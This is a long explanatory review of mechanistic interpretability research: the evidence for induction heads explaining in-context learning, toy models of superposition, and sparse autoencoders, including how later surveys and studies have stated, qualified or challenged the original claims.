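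The most direct evidence came from ablation. Olsson and colleagues ran a small model once and recorded where every head attended. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the other heads forced to attend where they had before. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. Because the attention patterns were fixed, removing a previous-token head left the induction head attending to the right place, so the result doesn't measure the whole circuit. They didn't ablate the large models. A larger model has more heads to remove and each removal takes more compute to evaluate, so the total compute grows faster than the model does.

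For large models, Olsson and colleagues gave examples from the 13-billion-parameter model, where they found heads that passed the random-token test and also performed more abstract tasks. One helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next. Another helped to classify lines such as "March snake: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. On problems like this, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct category. They suggested that such heads complete patterns approximately, matching similar tokens as well as identical ones.

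The two remaining arguments were theoretical. A circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it should improve predictions later in a text, because there is more text to copy from. Small and large models also gave similar results on most measurements, so the simplest guess was that they worked the same way.

### How strong did the authors think this was?

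Olsson and colleagues graded the evidence themselves. Their summary gives the strongest grade that any of the six arguments earned:

| Claim | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

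The bottom-right cell holds the famous claim, which is rated "medium" based on the timing argument alone. They graded the architecture experiment as weak evidence for the claim in large models, and said that the examples made it plausible and that the comparison with small models was an analogy. In the introduction, they described "preliminary and indirect evidence" for a "tantalizing hypothesis".

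They also explained how the timing argument could mislead. With about 15 snapshots of a large model, two events can look simultaneous when they aren't. The two events could also have a common cause. Perhaps the phase change is when a model first learns to use one layer's output in another, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. Large models have more heads available for those other mechanisms, which above some size might contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

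Two outside researchers added replications to the article. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that his group had tested the mechanism in two-layer models without MLP layers. When they made the previous-token head attend only to the previous token, they recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%, and letting the rule match on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The textbook account therefore explains nearly all of the previous-token head's effect, but leaves out perhaps a quarter of the induction head's. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the behavioural test to GPT-2 and a similar public model, GPT-Neo, and found likely induction heads in both. Neither replication tested the broader claim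 that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large models.

### Two measures of in-context learning

Since the GPT-3 paper of 2020, most people had used "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning from examples in a prompt. Olsson and colleagues knew this, but preferred to measure it by how much a model's loss falls over the course of a text, because this was more general and didn't depend on a choice of tasks. They acknowledged that this measure doesn't isolate particular abilities.

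After the phase change, the score was about the same for every model, from a tiny two-layer transformer to the one with 13 billion parameters. The large models did predict better at every position, but they gained most of that advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, all the models improved by about the same amount. By this measure, a two-layer model does as much in-context learning as a model thousands of times its size, which few people would accept about few-shot learning. A reader who takes "induction heads explain most in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning is therefore relying on something that Olsson and colleagues didn't measure, apart from a few examples.

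### What surveys kept

Ferrando and colleagues use the mechanistic definition of "induction head", as they specify in a footnote. By that definition, a researcher has to find both a high attention score and the earlier head that the induction head depends on. This definition and the two-head circuit that Rai and colleagues use as their first example both rely on the best-supported part of the original work, although its detailed analysis of weights covered small models without MLP layers.

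Bereska and Gavves, on the other hand, describe induction circuits as enabling in-context learning. This could mean that the circuits contribute to in-context learning, for which Olsson and colleagues had good evidence in small models and some evidence in large ones. It could also mean that in-context learning depends on them. The phrase includes no model size or measure of in-context learning, so a student can't tell which is meant. A teaching chapter from the Bau Lab, a university research group that studies how neural networks work internally, focuses on the role of induction heads in in-context learning, so its readers learn the definition of induction heads and the explanation of in-context learning together.

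*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* is more careful in one way. It calls induction heads "assumed critical" for in-context learning because the two appear together, asks for further ablation studies, and notes that the theory leaves out MLP layers. But the same sentence cites the GPT-3 paper for in-context learning and Olsson and colleagues for the evidence. The GPT-3 paper is about few-shot learning, while Olsson and colleagues' timing evidence is about loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. Each citation is reasonable by itself, but together they present that evidence as support for a claim about few-shot learning.

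Barez and colleagues use the induction head as a running example for the whole field, with a case study headed "Induction Heads" in each of three chapters, on extracting features, on circuits and on how models change during training. Dividing the material this way suits the subject because the circuit and the phase change are separate findings with separate evidence. But none of the three headings mentions in-context learning, and anyone who reads only the circuits chapter will miss the case study on training.

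### Later tests

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vectors, a rival explanation of few-shot learning. Todd and colleagues, and independently Hendel and colleagues, had found that certain heads produce these vectors, which are compact representations of the task in a prompt. For example, a prompt might list ten words with their opposites and then an eleventh word. If researchers average the outputs of these heads over many such prompts and add the result to the model's computation on a prompt without useful examples, the model still tends to give the opposite.

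To find the heads responsible, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. If it rose from 0.10 to 0.25, for instance, the head's function-vector score on that prompt would be 0.15.

They scored every head in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, for both induction and function vectors, and compared the top 2% on each. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were related, with function-vector heads typically at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads about as high for function vectors.

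When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell by more than when they removed random heads. This agrees with earlier studies that they cite as evidence for induction heads, including one by Crosbie and Shutova (2024) and one on a model with 66 billion parameters. Then they removed induction heads again but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, accuracy then fell about as much as when they removed random heads. When they instead removed function-vector heads and spared the top induction heads, accuracy still fell a lot. They concluded that the earlier studies had probably credited induction heads with the effects of heads that acted as both kinds.

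Sparing those heads may bias the comparison. Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis was about heads that pass the random-token test and also do something more abstract, and their classification head is the kind that might score highly on both measures. If so, the procedure leaves in place some of the best candidates for the 2022 claim and then finds that the remaining induction heads matter little. This objection is fair for heads with both properties, but it doesn't explain why removing function-vector heads outside the top 2% for induction did so much damage. That result is the stronger evidence that few-shot learning depends on something besides induction.

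The results were different for the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference between early and late loss. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, which gives the 2022 article some support by its own measure. But the gap between the two effects shrank as models grew, which makes the claim less likely to hold for much larger ones. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head had no more effect than removing random heads. This seems to conflict with the strong causal evidence from 2022, but these small models had MLP layers, and Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads differently, replacing each head's output with its average instead of zero.

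These results count against the claim that induction heads are the main cause of few-shot learning, at least in models with one to seven billion parameters. They don't count against the behavioural test, which Yin and Steinhardt used themselves, or the two-head mechanism, which they didn't examine. In their smallest model, the two kinds of head they compared mattered about equally, so an experiment on a model small enough for a classroom could easily give the wrong impression of larger ones. The 2024 surveys came out before these results and could not have covered them.

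Induction heads may still matter for few-shot learning during training. Yin and Steinhardt followed the training of seven models and found that induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around the time induction heads appeared and kept rising. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, while no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, though they acknowledge that some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

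They also considered whether the heads that seemed to change were instead doing both jobs, with their induction scores falling as their attention spread. They thought this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with little sign of induction still hurt accuracy. They suggest testing the stepping-stone idea by removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. If function-vector heads don't develop, the model would need induction heads to learn an ability that it no longer needs them for once trained. Olsson and colleagues had allowed for something like this when they wrote that their case was stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

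## What was claimed for superposition, and what do surveys say now?

Superposition is harder to test than induction. Researchers know which token an induction head should attend to, but nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network to compare with its number of dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on features they had made up. They showed that such networks can hold more features than they have dimensions. Surveys haven't always distinguished this result from the separate question of whether large models do the same.

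### The toy model

The network takes a list x of n numbers, one for each feature, compresses it into a shorter list h of m numbers, and tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction in the hidden layer. The network uses the same directions to read the features back. Its output for a feature is the dot product of that feature's direction with h, plus a bias, and the ReLU then replaces any negative result with 0. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance I:

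L = Σ (over inputs) Σ (over features i) I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Each input number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The zeros represent how rarely most features occur in real data. For example, most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King, and most image patches don't contain a dog's head.

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU. However sparse the inputs were, it learned only the m most important features and ignored the rest. Its loss behaves roughly like

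Σ I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ (i ≠ j) I_j (W_j · W_i)².

The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum grows whenever two directions overlap, because each feature then disturbs the other's output, an effect called interference. Without a ReLU, representing an extra feature never shrinks the left-hand sum enough to offset the growth that overlap causes in the right-hand sum.

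The ReLU changes the trade-off because it can remove interference between features. When only one feature is active, a feature pointing away from it gets a negative output, which the ReLU sets to 0, so it adds no error. A negative bias can push a small positive output below 0, and the ReLU then removes that too.

### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose five equally important features, A to E, have directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon in two dimensions. Every input is either 0 or 1, each direction has a squared length of 1.447, and each feature has a bias of −0.447. The dot product of two directions is then 0.447 if they are neighbours, 72 degrees apart, and −1.171 if they are 144 degrees apart.

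If only A is active, its own output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its neighbours B and E get 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. C and D get −1.171 − 0.447, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the network recovers all five values exactly from two numbers.

If A and C are both active, each lowers the other's output. Each gets 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which becomes 0, so the network fails to recover either. B lies between them and gets interference from both, so its output is 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447 even though it is absent.

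| Active features | Output A | Output B | Output C | Output D | Output E | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The pentagon is therefore a good arrangement only if features rarely occur together. The alternative is to give A and B a dimension each and always guess the average value for C, D and E. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, the pentagon's average squared error is about 0.03, against 0.14 for the alternative. If each feature is active half the time, the pentagon's error is about 1.5, against 0.75 for the alternative.

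Exact recovery also depends on the inputs being 0 or 1. If A is active at half strength, its output is 0.724 − 0.447 = 0.276 instead of 0.5. A network trained on values between 0 and 1 has to balance this shrinkage against interference. When Elhage and colleagues trained on five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, they still got a regular pentagon, with a slight negative bias and slightly lengthened directions.

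### What the experiments found

Sparsity and importance together determined which features the network stored and how it stored them. The network had five dimensions for 20 features of decreasing importance. When the inputs were dense, it stored only the five most important features, each in its own dimension. As the inputs became sparser, it also stored less important features in opposite pairs, with each pair sharing a dimension, and the most important features were the last to share.

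The changes between these arrangements looked sudden, and Elhage and colleagues compared them to phase changes in physics. They studied the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The network can leave out one feature or store both in opposite directions, which works unless both are active at once.

A simple case with inputs of 0 or 1 shows why the best choice switches abruptly. Suppose two features are each active with probability p, and the first has importance 1 while the second has importance I, which is at most 1. Ignoring the second feature gives a loss of I × p(1 − p). Storing both gives a loss of (1 + I) × p², because both are lost whenever they occur together. Storing both therefore gives the lower loss when p is below I / (1 + 2I). This threshold is one third if the features are equally important, but only about 8% if the second is a tenth as important. As p falls below the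 threshold, the length of the second feature's direction in the best solution jumps from 0 to 1.

Outside researchers replicated the basic results and added some complications, which Elhage and colleagues published with the article. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases. He found that some transitions were smooth, and that the network sometimes stored both features in nearly the same direction and confused them. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the phase diagram looked quite different with other activation functions, so the diagram lecturers show describes how ReLU networks behave.

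Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself. They divided the squared length of the feature's vector by the sum of the squared projections of all the feature vectors, including its own, onto that vector's direction. This gives 1/2 for a feature in an opposite pair and 2/5 for one in a pentagon. When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at values corresponding to opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and square antiprisms.

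These shapes depend on the features being alike and independent. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon about two and a half times as rare as the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. Features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions where possible, and features that never occurred together got opposite ones. The researchers thought there was "a good chance" that the geometry was at least partly specific to the toy model.

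"Toy Models of Superposition" also reported that superposition made its toy networks more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. An attacker can use the overlaps between features to disturb an important feature through many others. The paper was cautious about how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition explains, since there were already convincing explanations that didn't involve it.

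### Storing features and computing with them

The pentagon network only stores its inputs and reads them back, but a layer in a real network also has to compute something new. To study this, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each input, now ranging from −1 to 1. The exact solution uses two neurons for each feature, one for positive values and one for negative. They gave the network 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 of them exactly.

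The network used each neuron for a single feature when features were common, and for many when each feature was active one time in a thousand. Even then it computed useful approximations, so it was computing with features in superposition.

In one pattern they found, a neuron takes 2a − ½b as input, where a and b are two features, and adds half its activation to the output for a and twice its activation to the output for b. If a is 0 and b is −1, the activation is 0.5, so the output for b is correctly 1 and the output for a is off by only 0.25. If a is 1 and b is 0, the activation is 2, so the output for a is correctly 1, but the output for b is 4 instead of 0. A second neuron, active when a is positive, corrects this by pushing the output for b below 0, which the final ReLU then sets to 0.

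They left open whether the absolute value is typical of what networks can compute this way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports a later result by Adler and Shavit (2024) on certain families of sparse logical tasks. A fixed-depth network that can compute every task in such a family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers, so estimates of how many features a layer can store shouldn't be used as estimates of how many it can compute with.

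### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, and Bereska and Gavves list two others.

The simpler one is rotation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features. One feature activates both neurons equally, so its direction is (1, 1). The other activates the first neuron and suppresses the second by the same amount, so its direction is (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, which makes them polysemantic. But there are no more features than dimensions, and the directions are perpendicular, so the next layer can read each feature without interference. A researcher who looked at one neuron at a time would see the same mixture of features as in a network with superposition.

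Features are especially likely to be rotated relative to the neurons where nothing in the architecture favours individual neurons. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives features some tendency to align with neurons. The residual stream has no such function, so its axes are arbitrary. Bereska and Gavves point out that a network could use combinations of neurons even where the architecture favours individual ones.

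The other explanation is redundancy, which they credit to Marshall and Kirchner (2024). Some training methods add noise, for instance by switching off random neurons. A network can protect a feature from this noise by spreading copies of it over several neurons, and neurons that hold copies of several features become polysemantic. This can happen even if the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

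If the cause is rotation, a change of axes would separate the features, but if it is superposition, no set of axes can. In that case researchers need a larger set of directions, which is why they turned to sparse autoencoders.

### Features as directions

In superposition, the directions that represent features overlap, so the idea presupposes the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues divide that hypothesis into two claims. The first is that a network's activations break down into features that people can understand independently of one another. The second is that each feature has a direction, and an activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is active. The features can still be complicated functions of the input.

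The best-known evidence that networks represent features as directions comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". Elhage and colleagues also had theoretical reasons to expect this. A layer's weights naturally produce directions, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature represented this way in one step. What a network learns about the feature in one context may also carry over more easily to others. The researchers suspected that networks would rarely represent features in other ways, and asked for experiments to check.

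The circle of weekdays found by Engels and colleagues is the standard exception to the idea that every feature is one-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if it splits into independent patterns or is a mixture of patterns that never occur together. By this definition the circle is irreducible, so they count it as one two-dimensional feature.

The exception is less clear-cut because, as Elhage and colleagues noted, whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. One could treat the seven days as seven features that rarely occur together. Seven directions can form a regular heptagon in two dimensions, and with a suitable length and bias a ReLU can read back each day exactly, as in the pentagon. The heptagon and the circle put the days in the same places, but the circle implies calendar order, while seven unrelated features could be in any order.

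A circular representation doesn't refute superposition, since a network could overlap two-dimensional features as well as single directions. But it makes features harder to count. The days of the week on a circle are evidence of superposition if they count as seven features in two dimensions, but not if they count as one two-dimensional feature.

### How the wording changed

Elhage and colleagues list "Superposition is a real, observed phenomenon" as their first result. The line above the list limits it to their toy models, so a slide that quotes only the bullet point presents a result about toy networks as one about networks in general.

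They also strengthened their own text after publication. In the current version on Anthropic's website, the introduction says that their theory "explains why neurons are sometimes 'monosemantic'", meaning responsive to a single feature, and sometimes polysemantic. The September 2022 introduction did not include this claim. They kept the warning, a few paragraphs later, that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

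Bereska and Gavves reproduce the toy model in a separate box, with the equations, the loss and the assumptions about sparsity and importance. They label their main box on superposition as a hypothesis, but at the end of the toy-model box they describe superposition as "observed in neural networks trained on real data". They give no evidence for this in the box, though they do say nearby that researchers have often worked with simplified models and that it is important to study practical ones.

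The surveys also repeat an optimistic estimate of how many features a layer can hold. They note that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in an n-dimensional space grows exponentially with n, and suggest that a network may use these directions to encode its features. Elhage and colleagues mention the same fact but explain why it overstates what a network can use. A layer has to recover its features even when several are active at once. If each feature is active a fixed fraction of the time, they calculate that the number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Up to an unknown constant factor, their formula allows about 22 features per dimension if each is active 1% of the time, and about 145 if each is active 0.1% of the time.

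Rai and colleagues list the 2022 article among studies that used only toy or small models, but they do so in their explanation of universality, where a reader looking up superposition might miss it. Sawant and Krejčí treat superposition as an established cause of polysemantic neurons, as do Barez and colleagues in one chapter, but Zhao marks the main statement about it as informal.

Writers can also omit the caveat without saying anything false. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as coming from a hypothesis about features that was "empirically verified in a toy setting" and then scaled into a practical tool, and presents this as a model for other research. The description is accurate about the toy setting, but it doesn't address whether the hypothesis is true of the networks people use the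 tool on.

Shi and colleagues begin more cautiously than most, saying that superposition "was proposed to explain" polysemantic neurons. Their definition also excludes rotation. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder (a method for reading features back from the activations) recovers each one to a stated accuracy.

How much of a feature can be recovered depends heavily on the type of decoder. If two rare features share one dimension in opposite directions, a ReLU decoder recovers almost all the variation in each, while the best linear decoder recovers half. In the pentagon with features active 5% of the time, the decoder described above accounts for about 87% of the variation in each feature. Those features would count as represented at a threshold of 85% but not at 95%, so a survey's count of the features a layer "represents" means little unless the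 survey gives both the decoder and the threshold.

### Evidence beyond the toy model

In 2022, the evidence for superposition in real networks was mostly that the toy model fitted what researchers had already seen. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. Those layers detect more specific and rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges, so the toy model predicts more superposition there. This evidence is suggestive but weaker than a prediction made in advance, and it assumes that polysemantic neurons indicate superposition.

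Sparse probing was an early attempt to study the internals of working language models. A researcher trains a probe to detect a property using only a few neurons, then varies the number and measures the probe's accuracy. If one neuron is enough, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for the property. If accuracy keeps rising with more neurons, the property is spread across several. Bereska and Gavves credit Gurnee and colleagues (2023) with pioneering the study of superposition in practical transformers. But this spread alone doesn't establish superposition, because a rotation also spreads features over several neurons.

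More recent theory is mainly about how many dimensions a layer needs. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues on decoders that are a single linear map. To recover every combination of active features, such a decoder needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number of features active at once. More powerful methods, which search for the sparsest explanation of an activation, need a width proportional to the number itself, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 100 features active at once, and ignoring constants, that means about 10,000 dimensions for the linear decoder and a few hundred for the search methods. The next layer of the network has to read features in a single step, so it may be unable to recover some that a researcher's search method can.

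Anthropic researchers have since found that superposition causes problems for studying weights as well as activations. In the pentagon, A and B have a connection of 0.447 although they are unrelated. The bias hides its effect when A is active alone, but anyone reading the weights would see the connection and might take it for part of the computation. In their 2025 note, Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights. They had come to consider them a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than on one particular input. This is a reason to care about superposition if it exists in large models, but the experiments were again on toy models.

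A competitive model without superposition would show that networks don't need it, but existing models might still use it. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks by penalising large activations, though this raised the loss. They expected the loss to rise considerably in large models with a fixed number of neurons. However, they pointed out that the real limit is computation. A mixture-of-experts model runs only some blocks of neurons on each input, so extra neurons need less computation and superposition may no longer be the best strategy. Bereska and Gavves describe a less complete success in ordinary transformers, where a different activation function produced more neurons with a single meaning but made the others harder to interpret.

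### What would count against the hypothesis

Whether superposition occurs depends largely on how we define a feature. If any direction in activation space defines a feature, as Zhao's definition allows, even a two-dimensional layer has infinitely many, so superposition is true by definition. If a feature is whatever would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, nobody can list a model's features without first training that larger network. Elhage and colleagues admitted that this definition was slightly circular and listed a statistical test for superposition as an open question. A fair test needs a list of features identified another way and evidence that the model uses them.

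Given such a list, it would be close to decisive evidence against the need for superposition in a particular layer if a set of perpendicular directions, no more numerous than the layer's dimensions, accounted for everything that later layers use. Any polysemantic neurons would then be the result of rotation or redundancy. To show this, researchers would have to remove everything outside those directions and find that the model behaved as before, including on rare inputs, because superposition is supposed to accommodate rare features.

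Good results from a sparse autoencoder are not strong evidence that a network's own features overlap. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues that tested autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points. These scored nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders on several common evaluations.

Training experiments could test the explanation more directly. In the toy model, making features more common or adding dimensions reduces superposition. Researchers could train language models that differ only in how often certain topics appear in their data, or in how wide their layers are. If neurons stayed just as polysemantic when the layers had ample dimensions for the features, redundancy or rotation would become the more likely cause.

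The pentagon also predicts that when two features that rarely occur together are both active, the model should sometimes lose them or respond as if a third were present. Researchers could pick features with overlapping directions, write prompts that combine them, and check for these mistakes. Finding none would be evidence against the toy model's simple readout, although later layers of a real network might be correcting the mistakes.

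## What was claimed for sparse dictionary learning, and what do surveys say now?

Researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for the larger set of directions implied by superposition, and the early results on real language models were striking. But researchers had no list of a model's true features to check the autoencoders' latents against, so most of the later dispute is about what to check instead.

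### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher picks one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer, and records the activation vector h there for a very large number of tokens. The SAE then processes each h in two steps:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder, on the first line, turns h into a long list z with one number for each latent. Most of these numbers are 0. The decoder, on the second line, rebuilds h by adding up the latents' directions (the columns of D), each scaled by its latent's activation. Training minimises

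‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i,

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latent activations.

The list z is longer than h, so without the penalty the encoder could copy its input, as Rai and colleagues point out. Usually, each column of D must also have length 1. Barez and colleagues explain that the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking its latents and lengthening its directions, without making fewer latents active.

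The researcher chooses the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so that number isn't an estimate of how many features there are. Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, came with a warning that even 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features.

Older forms of dictionary learning searched for the best z separately for each input, which is too slow for a language model's activations. An SAE's encoder has to compute z in one step. Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) defended this restriction by arguing that the model's own layers also work in one step, but Shi and colleagues note that Rajamanoharan's team did not test this argument.

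### Shrinkage

The penalty depends on how active a latent is, as well as whether it is active. Suppose one latent is active, its direction is exactly right and its true size is 1. If λ is 0.2 and the SAE gives the latent the value f, the loss is

(1 − f)² + 0.2f.

At f = 1 the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.2. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.19 at f = 0.9, where the error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18. Training therefore pushes the latent down to 0.9 even though the SAE has found the right direction. For a true size a, the best value is a − 0.1, or 0 if a is below 0.1, so weak activations shrink by a larger fraction than strong ones.

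Later designs avoid this in different ways. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets anything below it to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. A gated SAE decides which latents are active in one calculation and sets their sizes in another, with the penalty only on the first. For three latents with perpendicular directions, the simplest designs would give these values:

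| Design | True size 1 | True size 0.2 | True size 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with penalty, λ = 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Fixing shrinkage improved reconstruction but did not clearly improve anything else. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, at many places in the models they tested, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for equally good reconstruction. Most of that gain came from better directions, and only a small part came from removing shrinkage. In a blind comparison, human raters found the two designs about equally interpretable.

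Another practical problem is that many latents stop activating during training and never recover. In very wide SAEs, this can happen to up to 90% of latents. Gao and colleagues (2025) kept the figure to 7% in a TopK SAE with 16 million latents, which they trained on activations from GPT-4.

### What happened at scale

*Towards Monosemanticity* covered only a one-layer model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. They trained SAEs of three sizes on activations from the middle of the model, the largest with about 34 million latents. Some latents responded to security holes in code, and others to flattery, deception or power-seeking. When the team held such a latent at a chosen value, the model's output changed in ways that matched the latent's description.

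The caveats were substantial. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were live, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Templeton and colleagues chose their examples from their successes and tuned the strength of each intervention by hand. They also expected the model to have orders of magnitude more features than their latents captured. Shi and colleagues conclude that the work showed SAEs can propose interesting candidates but did not measure how well those candidates would serve as safety monitors.

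Larger SAEs may not close the gap. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of variance that SAEs of different widths leave unexplained in one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^−0.317.

By this formula, an SAE with 16,000 latents leaves about 31% unexplained, and one with a million leaves about 22%. No number of latents would bring the unexplained share below 18.6%. That floor is extrapolated beyond the measured widths, so it could be wrong, and it applies to this kind of SAE, not to every possible method.

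The part of a model's activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct can strongly affect its behaviour. Marks and colleagues (2025) used SAE latents to find circuits for subject-verb agreement in a model with 70 million parameters. About 100 latents explained most of the behaviour, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This is good evidence that latents can give a shorter explanation than neurons. But removing what the SAEs had failed to reconstruct in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the short explanation relied on a remainder that nobody had interpreted.

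### Splitting and absorption

As an SAE gets wider, one latent often splits into several narrower ones. Barez and colleagues give a favourable example, in which a latent for the word "bank" splits into one for investment banks and another for river banks. But Makelov and colleagues (2025) showed that splitting can lower the training loss even when the data has no finer structure. Using data with two clusters in 100 dimensions, they compared the best possible dictionary of two latents with a random construction of 1,000. The larger dictionary had the lower loss at every penalty weight they tried up to about 7.

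Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", with perpendicular directions s and t of length 1. Both features are present on the word "short", so the activation is s + t. An SAE with a latent for each direction reconstructs this with both latents active at 1, for a total of 2.

If the second latent's direction is turned to point halfway between s and t, that latent can reproduce s + t by itself, with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower, so training pushes the latents toward this arrangement. The "starts with S" latent no longer activates on "short" but still activates on "snake" and "sun". A researcher who looks at the inputs that activate it will see only words that start with S, so the label will look right.

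Chanin and colleagues (2025), who worked out this effect, also found it in Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", but a latent for that particular word did. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Across the SAEs they tested, average absorption rates reached about 35%. These rates depend on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and the test covers only spelling, so the rates don't show how often a latent for something like deception would miss cases.

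Absorption also occurs without superposition, since s and t don't overlap. Shi and colleagues stress that such failures are evidence about the method. They leave open whether the model's own features overlap.

Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent absorption with Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange latents in nested groups. The smallest group has to reconstruct the activation by itself, as does each larger group, so the general latents in the smallest group can't rely on specialised latents outside it. On the spelling test, absorption fell from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. The drawback is that the researcher imposes a hierarchy that the model may not have.

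### Would a second SAE find the same latents?

Surveys report very different figures for how many features one SAE shares with another. Barez and colleagues write that often fewer than half the features stay the same when researchers retrain an SAE from different random starting weights. Shi and colleagues report a comparison by Leask and colleagues (2025) in which 94% of one SAE's latents had a counterpart in another.

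The two figures may conflict less than they seem to. Leask and colleagues used small SAEs with 3,072 latents, and counted two latents as counterparts if their directions were within about 46 degrees of each other. That is far closer than chance would produce in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but the directions can still differ, and a stricter rule would give a lower figure.

Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the stable latents, those that recur across training runs, carried most of the information useful for reconstructing activations and predicting the model's output. The unstable latents mostly responded to rare surface patterns and had weak individual effects, but together they occupied much the same part of activation space in each run. A claim about what an SAE represents as a whole may therefore still hold after retraining, even if a claim about one of its rarer latents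 does not.

Even a stable latent may not be a basic unit. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions that a first SAE had learned from GPT-2. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance among those directions, using about four of its own latents for each. They interpreted many of the original latents as combinations of simpler concepts, but didn't test whether GPT-2 itself uses those concepts.

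### What a high score shows

Researchers have to score SAEs indirectly. They commonly have a language model describe a latent from the inputs that activate it most, and then check whether the description predicts where else the latent is active.

An earlier experiment shows why a convincing description is weak evidence. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) gave annotators the sentences that scored highest along different directions in the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. The annotators saw a pattern in 80% of cases when the direction was one of the model's own coordinates, 82% when the direction was random, and 14% when the sentences themselves were chosen at random. A random direction still groups similar sentences together, and people can describe the similarity.

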